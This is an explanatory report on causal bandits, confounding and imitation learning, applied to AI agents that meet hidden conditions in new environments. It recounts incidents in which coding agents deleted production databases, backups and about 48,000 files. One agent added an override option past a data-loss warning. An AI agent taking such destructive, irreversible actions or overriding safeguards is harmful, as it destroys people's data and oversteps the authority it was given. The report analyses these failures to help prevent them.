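# How AI agents can detect hidden conditions that make learned behaviour wrong in a new environment

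## When the same instruction needs a different action

An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal by running commands, calling other software or moving a robot's joints, choosing each step based on the result of the last one. Agents learn which actions work by training in a set of environments, and what they learn depends on conditions that nobody wrote into the instruction. When one of those conditions changes and the agent does not observe the change, an action that used to be right can become wrong. Statisticians, roboticists and developers of language-model agents study this problem, mostly under different names.

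Suppose an agent has often followed the instruction "delete the old records" in a test copy of a company's database. Deleting every row older than a certain date is correct in the copy, because people use it only for testing. Then the agent gets the same instruction while connected to the live database. The tables have the same names and columns and much the same rows, but the old rows now include contracts still in force and the company's tax files, so deleting them would be ruinous.

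A similar case occurred in July 2026, when a developer reported that a coding agent, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, had dropped all 22 tables of a live database while repairing its structure, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026). The agent had run a planning command from the database tool Prisma that needs a disposable scratch database, but the address set for the scratch database was that of the live one. *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (Madden, 2026) explains that Prisma wipes the scratch database at the start of every run without asking for confirmation, because wiping it is normal. Madden blames tools more than agents, a verdict that deserves some caution because Madden leads the team behind Prisma and the post promotes a version without scratch databases. The explanation of how the data was lost doesn't depend on that verdict. The car-rental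 software firm PocketOS had a similar loss in April 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Claude powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* describes a routine task in a staging environment (a rehearsal copy of the real system) that ended with the production database and its backups deleted. The outage lasted 30 hours, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026).

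### Instruction, environment and success test

Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *When Successful Strategies Fail*, study agents that work by typing commands into a terminal. They write a task as (I, E, G), where I is the instruction, E is the environment (the files, programs, permissions and services the agent works with), and G is the test that decides whether the agent succeeded. In their example, an agent saves its result to a folder on the unstated assumption that it may write there. In a changed environment, E′, the folder is read-only. I and G are the same, but the old sequence of commands no longer completes the task.

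A *hidden condition* is a feature of the environment that the agent does not observe and that changes which action is right for the same instruction. The learned action passes G in E and fails G in E′. Singh and colleagues also require that some other course of action can still pass in E′, because they use such pairs of environments to measure agents. Real deployments don't guarantee such an alternative, and sometimes the best an agent can do is stop. Their definition also ties the change to a particular strategy. An agent that would have saved its result somewhere else is not affected by the read-only folder.

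In the database example, G should require both that the old rows no longer clutter the working tables and that nobody loses a record they still need. If G checked only that the old rows were gone, deletion would pass in both databases, and the problem would be a bad check. With both requirements, deletion passes in the test copy, where nobody needs the records. In the live database, deletion fails, but moving the old rows to an archive passes. Because the same rule can give different results in different environments, Singh and colleagues define G as a function of both the agent's run and E. The agent may not learn the result when it acts, or ever.

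### Two models of acting on partial information

The simpler model is the *contextual bandit*. The agent repeatedly sees some features C (the context), picks one action X and receives a reward Y for it. It never finds out what the other actions would have earned. U stands for everything that affects the reward but that the agent can't observe.

*Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) treats a bandit as a small causal model in which each action is an intervention. The notation do(X = x) means that the agent itself sets the action to x, and P(Y | do(X = x)) is the distribution of rewards that follows. This can differ from P(Y | X = x), the distribution of rewards in records of the occasions when somebody chose x for reasons of their own. In these terms the best action for a given context c and hidden value u is

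x*(c, u) = the x that maximises E[Y | do(X = x), C = c, U = u],

where E[·] denotes an average. There is a hidden condition when x*(c, u) and x*(c, u′) differ although c is the same. The agent sees one situation, and there are two right answers.

A bandit cannot represent a sequence of steps within one task, so researchers use a *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP, for that. At step t the world is in a state s_t, and the agent receives an observation o_t that omits part of that state. The agent takes an action a_t, the state changes, and a reward may follow. The agent's *policy*, π, is the rule that turns its history of observations and actions into the next action. *AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) defines these parts for language-model agents that use software tools. The hidden state contains what the user really wants, how each tool works internally,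 and whether each service is running properly. The agent sees the conversation, the tools' names and descriptions, and the output of any tool it has already called.

The sequence matters because an early action can be a *probe*, taken mainly to learn which condition holds. Before deleting anything, the agent can check the database's address or whether anyone has written new rows in the last minute.

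### Where a condition can enter

*A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL* (Da, Turnau and colleagues, 2025) sorts the differences between a simulator and the real world into four kinds, based on the parts of a decision process. *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies the same four kinds to language-model agents.

- **What the agent observes.** A simulator can hand a robot the exact position of every object. A real camera misses whatever stands behind something else.
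- **Which actions exist.** Two tool servers can each register a tool under the same name, as Zhou and colleagues describe, and a call that used to be unambiguous no longer is.
- **How the environment responds.** An agent that was rebuilding a test environment treated Windows junctions, which are pointers to folders stored elsewhere, as ordinary folders. It followed them into live files and deleted about 48,000, according to SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*. The story rests on the developer's own Reddit post, which TechRadar's *Do not let programs run commands on your machine* describes as since deleted.
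- **What is rewarded.** A tool can carry a usage fee that its description leaves out, one of the cases Liu and colleagues propose for testing.

The last kind fits the definition, which holds the success test fixed, as long as the rule stays the same and the facts that go into it change. For example, "Finish the job at the lowest cost" is the same rule whether or not a tool charges a fee. The database example also belongs here. The delete command works identically in both databases and the screen looks the same, but the data it destroys is worth more in one than in the other.

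The four headings overlap, so they work better as a checklist of places to look than as a strict classification. For example, a read-only folder could count as an action that has disappeared or as an environment that responds differently. Zhou and colleagues put misleading tool descriptions under reward because agents use them to choose between tools, but they could as easily go under observation. Singh and colleagues use another set of four headings: perception, control, constraints on what is permitted, and dynamics.

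Da and colleagues measure the combined cost of such differences as the *sim-to-real gap*, the performance that a policy loses when it moves from the simulator to the real environment:

Γ(π) = ψ_s(π) − ψ_r(π).

Here π is a policy learned in simulation, ψ is any measure of performance, such as the share of tasks completed, and the subscripts s and r stand for simulated and real. (Da and colleagues write the gap as G(π); this report uses Γ to avoid a clash with the success test.) They require the same measure to be applied in the same way in both settings, because otherwise the difference could come from the measurement. A policy that completes 90% of its tasks in simulation and 60% in reality has a gap of 30 percentage points. We cannot tell from this total which of the four differences caused the loss, and some of the loss may come from changes that the agent observed correctly but handled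 badly.

### Confounders and effect modifiers

Two kinds of unobserved variable can mislead an agent that learns from past data, and they require different remedies. A *latent confounder* influenced both the actions recorded in the data and their outcomes. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a case in which unobserved variables determine both what a player is naturally inclined to choose and what the player wins. An *effect modifier* changes how well an action works, whether or not it influenced past choices.

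Suppose the agent learns from a log of human operators' actions. Half the databases were live and half were test copies. The operators knew which was which and deleted old rows only in the test copies, but they never recorded the kind of database. Every deletion in the log went well, so P(success | X = delete) is 1. If the operators had deleted old rows in every database, half the deletions would have been disasters, so P(success | do(X = delete)) is 0.5. The kind of database is a latent confounder that makes deletion look safer than it is.

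The standard remedy for confounding is to randomize. If a trial chooses at random whether to delete or archive the old rows in each database, the operators' knowledge can no longer affect the choice. Suppose that 95% of the databases in the trial are test copies and the rest are live. Deletion succeeds in every test copy and in no live database, while archiving succeeds 90% of the time in both. Overall, deletion succeeds in 95% of cases and archiving in 90%, so an agent that learns from this trial learns to delete. If that agent then works only on live databases, it fails every time, even though the trial was fair and the averages are correct.

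A hidden effect modifier can make learned behaviour wrong even when all the training data came from a randomized trial. Medical statisticians face the same problem when they apply a trial's result to a wider population. In *Sensitivity analyses for effect modifiers not observed in the target population*, Nguyen, Ackerman and colleagues (2018) point out that a treatment's average effect can differ between the trial and the population if the effect modifiers are distributed differently. This difference does not depend on confounding, and *Methods in causal inference. Part 2* describes effect modification for a randomly assigned treatment.

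The same variable can be both a confounder and an effect modifier, as the kind of database was in the operators' log. A variable can also be a confounder without changing which action is right. If operators prefer to delete at night, and all maintenance work goes a little better at night, the log makes deletion look better than it is, but the hour doesn't affect whether to delete or archive. A hidden condition is always a strong effect modifier, because it changes which action is best. Trial data may give no hint that such a variable exists. *A Sensitivity Analysis Framework Using the Proxy Pattern–Mixture Model* calls the effect of unmeasured modifiers "untestable" from the observed data. That limit applies to data already collected, and an agent working in the new environment can sometimes collect more.

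### Noise and visible changes

Many failures in a new environment are random noise rather than the effect of a hidden condition. For example, a delete command might time out once in a hundred attempts in both the test copy and the live database. The agent should then try again, because noise varies between attempts while the best action stays the same. A hidden condition usually persists, so trying again repeats the mistake. The two can look identical after a single failure. The agent can tell them apart by repeating the action if that is safe, but testing a delete command on live records does the damage before the agent learns the cause.

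A change that the agent can see is also a different case. If the word "production" appears at the top of the screen, the kind of database belongs to the context C instead of U. If the agent deletes the records anyway, the defect is in how it uses what it sees.

This boundary is hard to draw in practice. The Prisma command in the July incident contained the live database's address, and comparing that address with the project's settings would probably have exposed the mistake. "Hidden" therefore covers both facts the agent cannot observe and facts it could have found by looking. A probe can reveal the second kind, but for the first the agent has to depend on feedback after it acts or on somebody telling it.

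### Detection, diagnosis and revision

An agent that meets a hidden condition must notice that some assumption has failed (*detection*), identify which one (*diagnosis*), and change its plan accordingly (*revision*). Singh and colleagues take this division from earlier research on agents in open-ended worlds and apply it to software.

Detection, diagnosis and revision don't always happen together. An agent that tries to save a file and notices that the file isn't there has detected a problem, but it may not know the cause. The folder might be read-only, the disk might be full, or the path might be wrong. If the agent settles on a full disk, it may start deleting other files to make room, which is a harmful revision. An agent can also revise its plan without a diagnosis. If it finds rows from a minute ago in a supposed test copy, it can stop and ask before it knows what kind of database it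 is in. Whether stopping is worth the delay depends on how much worse a wrong deletion is than a late one.

An agent can diagnose a problem correctly and still not know the right way to change its action. Singh and colleagues mention restoring write access as one acceptable way around the read-only folder. That is sensible if the restriction is an accident, but if an administrator set it on purpose, the agent has overridden a decision it had no authority to change. The error message may well be the same in both cases.

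Some hidden conditions are easier for the agent to detect than others. A *loud* condition causes an error or another visible failure, as the read-only folder does. A *silent* condition lets the wrong action appear to succeed. For example, when the agent deletes the old records from the live database, the database returns the number of rows removed, just as the test copy did, and the mistake may go unnoticed until a customer complains days later.

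An alarming message does not by itself make a condition loud. Madden describes an agent that got a warning about data loss, added the override option the warning mentioned, and dropped 87 tables from the live database because a settings file pointed there. The same warning can appear for a test database that holds any data, so it was good evidence that data would be lost but told the agent almost nothing about whose data it was. To tell E from E′, an agent needs an observation that would differ between them.

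## Bandit problems with a hidden cause of both choice and reward

The choice an agent was about to make is an easily overlooked observation that can differ between two environments. If a hidden variable influences that choice, the intended action is evidence about the variable even before the agent acts. *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders* (Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl, 2015) describes an imaginary casino where using this evidence raises the best possible win rate from 30% to 45%.

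### The greedy casino

The slot machines stand in pairs, and exactly one machine in each pair blinks. A gambler walks up to machine 1 and either plays it or switches to its neighbour, machine 2. D is 1 if the gambler is drunk and 0 if sober. B is 1 if machine 1 is the one that blinks and 0 if it isn't. All four combinations of D and B are equally common. The pairs come from *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026), which retells the example more clearly.

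Sober gamblers avoid blinking machines and drunk gamblers prefer them, though neither group is aware of the habit. The casino has studied these habits and fitted its machines with sensors that detect drunk gamblers. The machines then adjust the odds so that the one the gambler prefers is always the worse one. The last two columns give the probability of winning.

| Situation | Gambler prefers | Machine 1 | Machine 2 |
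|---|---|---|---|
| Sober, machine 1 not blinking (D = 0, B = 0) | Machine 1 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Sober, machine 1 blinking (D = 0, B = 1) | Machine 2 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Drunk, machine 1 not blinking (D = 1, B = 0) | Machine 2 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Drunk, machine 1 blinking (D = 1, B = 1) | Machine 1 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

Gamblers who follow their inclination play machine 1 only in the top and bottom rows, so their win rate on it is

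P(Y = 1 | X = 1) = (0.10 + 0.20) / 2 = 0.15.

If an inspector sends people to machine 1 whatever they would have preferred, all four rows count equally:

P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) = (0.10 + 0.50 + 0.40 + 0.20) / 4 = 0.30.

A gambler who feels drawn to machine 2 but plays machine 1 must be in one of the two middle rows, and so wins with probability (0.50 + 0.40) / 2 = 0.45. The three figures are the same for machine 2.

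The law in the example requires a win rate of at least 30%. State inspectors assign random players to random machines, measure exactly 30% and approve the casino, while its ordinary customers win 15% of the time. (One sentence in the 2026 monograph gives 0.15 for random assignment too. That is a slip, because the monograph's own win rates of 0.15 with the inclination and 0.45 against it average to 0.30, the figure that *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* also gives.)

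### Why an ordinary algorithm finds two equal machines

Most bandit algorithms estimate each action's average reward and gradually favour the action with the highest estimate. Thompson sampling, for example, keeps a probability distribution over each machine's win rate, draws one value from each distribution, and plays the machine with the higher draw. Because the algorithm overrides the gambler's inclination without recording it, more data narrow both distributions around the same value, E[Y | do(X = x)] = 0.30.

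In every play, though, one machine is much better than the other. An algorithm's *regret* is the total expected reward it loses over all plays by not taking the best action. An agent that could see D and B would win 45% of the time, so Thompson sampling loses 0.15 per play, or 150 over 1,000 plays. Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl simulated 1,000 runs of that length and measured an average regret of 150.47.

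The problem also arises when the two machines have different win rates. In the second example, gamblers who follow their inclination win 40% of the time on machine 1 and 15% on machine 2, but gamblers assigned a machine at random win 35% and 37.5% of the time. Machine 1 therefore looks better in the casino's records, while machine 2 looks better in an experiment. An agent that trusts the experiment will always play machine 2 and win 37.5% of the time. The best policy is again to go against the inclination every time, which wins 45% of the time.

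### Choosing separately for each intention

Write X′ for the action the agent intends and Y_x for the reward it would get if it did x. An ordinary algorithm looks for the x with the highest E[Y_x], which is another way to write E[Y | do(X = x)]. Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl propose that the agent choose separately for each intention:

π*(x′) = the x that maximises E[Y_x | X′ = x′].

They call this rule the *regret decision criterion*. The 2026 monograph calls it the *counterfactual decision criterion*, because the agent considers what would happen if it took a different action from the one it is about to take. For a gambler drawn to machine 1, E[Y_1 | X′ = 1] is 0.15 and E[Y_2 | X′ = 1] is 0.45, so the rule selects machine 2.

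The gambler's intention helps because it narrows the four possible combinations of drunkenness and blinking to two. A gambler drawn to machine 1 is either sober with machine 1 not blinking or drunk with machine 1 blinking. The gambler can't tell which, but machine 2 is better in both cases, so the gambler can correct the choice without identifying the hidden condition.

Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee prove that the best policy of this kind is never worse than the best policy that ignores the intention:

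max over π(x | x′) of E[Y] ≥ max over π(x) of E[Y].

An agent that knows its intention can still disregard it, so every ordinary policy remains open to it. An algorithm that ignores the intention can provably lose as much as 0.5 per play, however long it runs. In the casino example the loss is only 0.15. A loss of 0.5 requires a casino that always pays gamblers who go against their intention and never pays the rest.

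The theorem compares the best policies, but the agent still has to find them. With K actions, it must estimate an average reward for each pair of intended and executed actions, which means K² averages instead of K. One algorithm in the monograph, Ctf-UCB, runs a separate copy of UCB (upper confidence bound) for each intended action. UCB is a standard method that picks the action whose reward could plausibly be highest given the data so far. The regret of Ctf-UCB after T plays is at most C·K·√(T log T) for some constant C, so the average loss per play shrinks towards zero.

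To collect the data, the agent stops before acting, notes the action it intended to take, and then picks an action at random. It records the result under both the intended action and the action taken. Causal Thompson Sampling, the algorithm in the 2015 paper, needs fewer of these experiments because it also uses existing records of people who acted as they intended. Those records already give the average reward for following an intention, so E[Y_1 | X′ = 1] = E[Y | X = 1]. The agent then needs experiments only for actions that differ from the intended one.

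In the casino simulation, average regret over 1,000 plays was 150.47 when the intention wasn't recorded. It was 11.03 for a plain Thompson sampler that treated the intention as one more context feature, and 0.94 for Causal Thompson Sampling. Almost all of the improvement therefore came from recording the intention. Causal Thompson Sampling also uses the old records and gives extra weight to whichever machine is ahead. Together these account for the further drop from 11.03 to 0.94, but the simulation doesn't separate their effects.

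A NIPS referee for *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders* objected that only one of the two algorithms could use the old records, and that the problem is just a contextual bandit once the agent can measure its intention. Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl agreed that a contextual bandit algorithm can solve the problem with the intention as context, and described this as the essence of their proposal. The referee is right about the mathematics, but the paper adds a reason to record the agent's intention, which most systems discard.

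### What happens when software replaces people

An intention exists only while someone or something still forms it, unlike other context features such as the database's name, which stays on the screen whatever the agent does.

The agent that learned from the randomized trial of deleting and archiving always deletes, and succeeds on the 95% of databases that are test copies. Suppose a second agent first finds out what an operator who knows whether the database is live would do, deletes if the operator would delete, and archives otherwise. It succeeds in 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0.90 = 99.5% of cases, and would still succeed in 90% if all the databases were live. But if the company no longer employs the operators, the second agent loses its only evidence about whether a database is live.

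Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee describe this as a trade-off between autonomy and performance, and extend the criterion from single choices to sequences of choices. In their example, a shop manager decides when to restock, influenced by factors that the inventory system doesn't record. The numbers are invented and extreme. The average reward per step is 0.9 when the system does the opposite of what the manager intends, and 0.1 when it does the same. A fully autonomous system that discards the manager's intention cannot reach 0.9.

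### When the inclination carries no information

Everything so far depends on the hidden variables' influence on the inclination. Suppose instead that each gambler's preference comes from a mental coin flip. The gamblers drawn to machine 1 are then spread evenly over all four rows, and both machines pay them 0.30 on average. In symbols, X′ is independent of Y_x, so

E[Y_x | X′ = x′] = E[Y_x] = 0.30 for every x and x′.

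No policy based on the intention can now win more than 30% of the time. Drink and lights still determine which machine is better, and an agent that could see them would win 45% of the time. The theorem holds here as an equality, so the extra estimates add work without improving the agent's results.

Between the two extremes, the benefit of going against the inclination grows in proportion to the hidden variables' influence on it. If the hidden variables set the inclination in a fraction q of plays and a coin flip sets it in the rest, going against the inclination wins with probability 0.30 + 0.15q, which is 0.375 at q = 0.5.

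Many software agents are probably closer to the coin flip than to the drunk gambler. If a program computes its first choice entirely from the context C, that choice provides no information beyond C. The choice adds information only if the hidden variable also influences it in some way other than through C. This can happen when a human operator knows something the logs don't contain, and it might happen when a large neural network responds to details in its input that nobody recorded as features.

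The criterion also assumes that the agent can overrule the inclination. *Compliance-Aware Bandits* (Della Penna, Reid and Balduzzi, 2016) points out that this is often impossible or unethical in medicine. A health app can recommend a treatment, but the patient decides, and the app receives data on that decision afterwards. Using that data carelessly brings the confounding back.

In one example from Della Penna and colleagues, a treatment lowers wellbeing by 0.25. Rich, healthy patients always take it and have a wellbeing of 0.75. Poorer, less healthy patients take it only if the app recommends it, and have a wellbeing of −0.25 with it and 0 without it. An algorithm that credits each outcome to the treatment the patient actually took will wrongly attribute the rich patients' good health to the treatment. If more than a quarter of the patients are rich, it will keep recommending the harmful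 treatment forever. An algorithm that credits each outcome to its own recommendation avoids this error, because the rich patients' health raises the average outcome of both recommendations equally. However, it can learn more slowly because it ignores what patients did. Della Penna and colleagues therefore combine several ways of assigning credit. In simulations based on a stroke trial, one such combination saved 9.2 more patients than random treatment did, compared with 7.9 for the best algorithm that ignored whether patients followed the recommendation.

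### A few hidden types behind many visible contexts

An agent may see too many contexts to try every action in each. Sen, Shanmugam and colleagues (2016), in *Contextual Bandits with Latent Confounders*, reduce the number of trials needed by assuming that a few hidden types explain all the rewards. They call the hidden variable a confounder, but in their model it links the visible context to the reward and doesn't influence past choices. This makes it an effect modifier that the context partly reveals.

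Let there be L visible contexts, K actions and m hidden types, where m is much smaller than L and K. The matrix A has one row per context and contains the probability of each hidden type in that context. The matrix W has one row per hidden type and contains the average reward of each action for that type. The full table of average rewards, U, is then their product:

U = AW.

Suppose an agent sees only a server's name. The hidden type is whether the server holds a test copy or a live database. The agent can delete old rows, archive them, or hide them by marking them as inactive. The second column below is A, and the last three are U.

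| Server name | Test copy / live | Delete | Archive | Hide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "test" | 1 / 0 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| "prod" | 0 / 1 | 0.00 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| "staging" | 0.95 / 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.61 |
| No label | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.70 |

The names "test" and "prod" settle the type, so the rewards in their rows are also the two rows of W. Every other row is a weighted average of them:

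0.95 × (1.00, 0.90, 0.60) + 0.05 × (0.00, 0.90, 0.80) = (0.95, 0.90, 0.61).

If an agent knows the first two rows and finds that deletion succeeds on 95% of staging servers, it can work out the 95/5 mix. It can then use the mix to predict how well hiding works there without trying it.

Sen and colleagues' algorithm, NMF-Bandit, explores on some turns and otherwise takes the action with the best estimated reward. On some exploratory turns, it tries actions from one small random set, the same for every context. It estimates A from the results using non-negative matrix factorization, which splits a table of non-negative numbers into two smaller tables. On other exploratory turns, it estimates W by dividing all the actions among different contexts and trying a few in each. It multiplies the two estimates to get an estimate of U.

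If an agent learns each context separately, its regret grows as L·K·log T. For NMF-Bandit the bound is of the order of

L · m⁵ · (log K)² · log T / Δ²,

where Δ is the smallest gap between the best and second-best action in any context. The number of actions now enters only through its logarithm, but the factor m⁵ is large. With ten hidden types it is 100,000, so taken at face value the bound is an improvement only for a huge number of actions. The algorithm did better than its bound in simulations. With m set to 10, it beat separate learning on film ratings with 1,600 contexts and only 750 films. Sen and colleagues first used software to fill in the missing ratings, which may have made the table more regular than real tastes are.

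The bound requires that the agent knows m, that the gap Δ is above zero, and that every hidden type has at least one context that identifies it for certain, as "test" and "prod" do. A and W must also vary enough that small random samples of their rows or columns preserve the differences between types.

Sen and colleagues measure regret against an agent that knows U but not the hidden type, so even an agent with zero regret would not know which type it is dealing with. On unlabelled servers, the comparison agent always archives and succeeds 90% of the time, whereas an agent that knew the type would delete in test copies, archive in live databases and succeed 95% of the time. On staging servers, deletion is the best action on average, but it destroys a live database one time in twenty. To do better, the agent needs to observe more about the particular server and update its belief about the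 type before it acts.

### Instruments and noisy measurements

A hidden variable can also distort the context that the agent relies on. Gong and Zhang (2022), in *Dual Instrumental Method for Confounded Kernelized Bandits*, use the example of air fares. A big conference raises both fares and the demand for seats, so the records make high fares look less harmful to sales than they are. The agent can avoid this error by using an *instrumental variable*, which is something that moves the fare but has no other connection with sales, such as the cost of fuel. Suppose that fuel becomes more expensive, fares rise by $10 and an airline sells 20 fewer seats. Since conferences don't affect the cost of fuel, the higher fare must have caused the loss, at two seats per dollar.

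An instrument must affect the fare (*relevance*), affect sales only through the fare (*exclusion*), and be independent of the hidden variable (*unconfoundedness*). Gong and Zhang also assume that each round's context and instrument come from the same distribution, independently of earlier rounds. Under these assumptions, their algorithm achieves close to the lowest possible regret. Without an instrument, an error remains however much data the agent collects.

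Their method solves only part of the problem of hidden conditions. In their model the reward is f(c, a) + e, where e is a hidden term added to what the action earns. Like the hour of the night in the maintenance work, e biases the agent's estimates but never changes which action is best. An instrument therefore removes confounding without revealing any hidden condition.

In other cases the agent sees the right variable, but inaccurately. For example, a health app may have to guess from sensor data whether its user is stressed. Such random errors tend to make the context's effect look weaker than it is, so standard algorithms can keep choosing badly. Guo, Xu and Murphy (2023), in *Online learning in bandits with predicted context*, correct for the errors and achieve a regret over T rounds that grows roughly as T^(2/3). Their method requires that the errors average zero and that the agent know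 their variance or be able to estimate it.

The measurement errors must also be too small to change which action is best. Guo and colleagues show why with an example in which the context is either 0.2 or −0.2. One action earns the context's value and the other earns its negative. If the measurement has the wrong sign 40% of the time, an agent that knows both reward rules still picks the wrong action 40% of the time. Each mistake lowers the reward by 0.4, so the agent loses 0.16 per round on average, and further learning can't reduce this. Their assumption excludes hidden conditions because the measurement always contains enough information to choose correctly.

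The correction can also make performance worse in practice. Guo and colleagues tested it in a simulation built from an exercise app's data. When rewards were fairly predictable, the correction often cut average regret by more than half. But at the app's real level of reward noise, standard UCB did better at two of the three levels of measurement error tested.

### What must stay the same between learning and use

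All these guarantees compare policies within one environment. Suppose the casino notices that customers have started to play against their inclinations, and swaps the two machines' odds in every row. Gamblers still feel the same inclinations, but those who go against them now win 15% of the time, half the rate they would get by choosing a machine at random. The policy that was "never worse" is now the worst one available. The swap doesn't change the agent's intention, so the agent can learn of it only from its losses.

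A change in the mix of gamblers does much less harm. Playing against the inclination would win 50% of the time if everyone were sober and 40% if everyone were drunk. The learned rule still works because it picks the best action in all four rows. More generally, a new mix is harmless if, for each inclination, the same action is best for every hidden value consistent with it.

The link between the hidden variables and the intention must also stay the same. If drunk gamblers began to avoid blinking lights, as sober ones do, they would be inclined to choose the better machine and should follow that inclination. Retraining an AI agent can also change this link, because it changes the process that produces the agent's first choice. What the agent learned about when to overrule its old inclinations may not apply to its new ones.

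In a model with hidden types, how much the agent must relearn depends on whether A or W has changed. If half of another company's staging servers are live, deletion there succeeds 50% of the time instead of 95%. Only one row of A is out of date, and the agent can correct it with a few observations and keep W. If actions work differently in the new environment, W is wrong, and so are the predictions for every context.

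Instruments and noise corrections can fail without any visible sign in the agent's records. An economic boom that raises both fuel prices and demand for travel makes fuel price an invalid instrument. An error variance estimated in a pilot study may be wrong for next year's sensor. An agent usually can't detect these failures with data from one environment, but it sometimes can by comparing several.

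## What data from other environments can and cannot reveal

Before acting in a new environment, an agent often has records of what people or other agents did elsewhere. These records can be misleading if they leave out something those people or agents knew. An agent with records from several environments can sometimes discover the omission, but it must still work out whether what it learned applies in the new environment.

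### Imitating an expert who knew more

In *imitation learning*, an agent learns to imitate an expert from records of the expert's situations and actions, without seeing the expert's rewards. In *On Covariate Shift of Latent Confounders in Imitation and Reinforcement Learning*, Tennenholtz, Hallak and colleagues (2021) study the case where the expert also saw a context that the records omit. The agent sees this context in the new environment and can practise there, but it receives no feedback on how well it is doing.

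In the database example, the log would list what the operators did with the old rows but not whether each database was live. The new agent can see whether its own database is live, but it doesn't know what the operators did in each case.

The log does show how often the operators took each action. Let d(s, a) be the share of its time that a policy spends in state s taking action a, averaged over all contexts and with later steps counting for less. Tennenholtz and colleagues define the expert's *ambiguity set* as all the deterministic policies for which

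d_new(s, a) = d_expert(s, a) for every s and a.

The left side uses the mix of contexts in the new environment, and the right side uses the mix in the records. The learner can test whether a policy belongs to the set by trying it, but it can't use the records to choose among the policies in the set.

Suppose half the databases are test copies, both in the log and in the new environment, and the operators deleted the old rows half the time and archived them the other half. Two policies match this log. One deletes in test copies and archives in live databases, and the other does the reverse. Theorem 1 of the paper shows that for any policy in the set other than the expert's own, there is some reward under which that policy is optimal and the expert's is not. Since the learner doesn't know the reward, it can't rule out any policy in the set.

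The learner can limit the damage by picking a member of the set at random at the start of each task. If a fraction α of the set is optimal, its average reward is at least α times the best possible reward plus (1 − α) times the reward of the worst member. In the example, that is a 50% success rate, compared with 0% for a learner that settles on the reverse policy.

An uneven mix would remove the ambiguity. If 70% of the databases are test copies in both places and the operators deleted 70% of the time, the reverse policy no longer fits, because it would delete only 30% of the time. The learner can then recover the operators' rule from the deletion rate alone, but only if it knows that the log had the same mix it sees now.

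### Opposite experts with identical records

Now suppose that the mix may have been different. Two operators with opposite habits can then leave the same log:

| | Operator 1 | Operator 2 |
|---|---|---|
| In test copies | Deletes | Archives |
| In live databases | Archives | Deletes |
| Databases in the log, test / live | 70% / 30% | 30% / 70% |
| What the log shows | 70% deletions, 30% archivings | 70% deletions, 30% archivings |

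Both operators may have been doing their jobs perfectly. Operator 1's company still needs the old records in its live database. Operator 2's company must by law erase old customer records from its live database, but its testers need those records in their copies. Each operator would fail every time at the other's company, whatever mix of databases the new agent meets, so an agent that imitates the wrong operator fails completely.

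Theorem 2 generalises this example. If actions lead to the same next states in every context, and there are at least as many contexts as actions, there are always two experts whose records are indistinguishable, and each is optimal under one reward and the worst possible under another. The proof assigns a different action to each of several contexts, then moves every assignment along by one and changes how common the contexts are so that the total use of each action stays the same.

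The theorem covers what an agent can conclude from the records alone. Most people would guess that the log came from a company like Operator 1's, and an agent with general knowledge of companies could too. A limit on how much the mix can have changed would also help. If 70% of the new agent's databases are test copies, the odds of a test copy are 7 to 3. The log could have come from Operator 2 only if the odds there were 3 to 7, about 5.4 times lower. An agent that knows the odds differ by less than that factor can rule out Operator 2.

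Tennenholtz and colleagues tested how imitation degrades in a simulated recommender system, using 100 runs by an expert that saw 20 features of each user. They shifted the distribution of these features step by step until it was the mirror image of the one in the records. The imitator's score fell from optimal to catastrophic, but its training measure still indicated success and so did not reveal the problem. The researchers chose severe distributions and acknowledge that real users may not resemble them.

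### When only the transitions depend on the context

Imitation is easier if the context affects what happens next but not what is rewarded. For example, a robot may have to reach a goal in buildings with different walls. The records include the robot's positions but not the walls, and the reward depends only on its position. Two policies with the same d(s, a) then earn the same reward. By Theorem 3, every policy in the ambiguity set is optimal if every context in the new environment also occurs in the records.

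In a simulated test on a 15-by-15 grid, the learner did about equally well whether the walls in the records followed the same distribution or a different one.

However, the proof of Theorem 3 establishes less than the theorem states. It shows that a matching policy earns as much in the new environment as the best policy earned in the expert's contexts. If the new environment is easier, another policy may earn more there. Suppose the way to the goal is open in buildings A and B and blocked in building C. The expert sets off in A and B but stays put in C.

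| | Building A (open) | Building B (open) | Building C (blocked) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the expert's runs | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| Share of the learner's runs | 50% | 25% | 25% |

The expert set off in half its runs and reached the goal each time. A learner that sets off only in building A does the same, so its behaviour matches the records exactly. But it could succeed in 75% of its runs by setting off in building B too. The theorem does hold if the best achievable reward is the same under both mixes, which is roughly true if the robot can always reach the goal.

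Whether imitation works depends on what the omitted context influences. Bareinboim and colleagues give a graphical condition for when an agent can match an expert's performance by copying the expert's recorded behaviour.

### Adding a reward signal

If the learner also receives rewards in the new environment, it can find out which of the two operators to imitate. It could then ignore the records, but they may still reduce how much it has to explore. One way to use them is to subtract a penalty from the learner's reward whenever its behaviour differs from the expert's. But when the mix of contexts has changed, this penalty can push the learner towards the wrong policy.

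Tennenholtz and colleagues correct for this by weighting some of the expert's recorded runs more heavily than others. Each run took place in a single context, so reweighting the runs changes the mix of contexts even though nobody recorded the contexts. The algorithm searches for the weights that make the expert's behaviour most similar to the learner's current behaviour, and then computes the penalty. With enough data, some set of weights reproduces the mix in the new environment, so the best policy incurs no penalty.

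They prove that one version of the algorithm gets within ε of the best solution using on the order of 1/ε⁴ samples, but they don't prove that the expert's records speed up learning. In their simulations of robots that feed, dress, bathe and give drinks to patients, agents with the records did better than agents without them in all four tasks.

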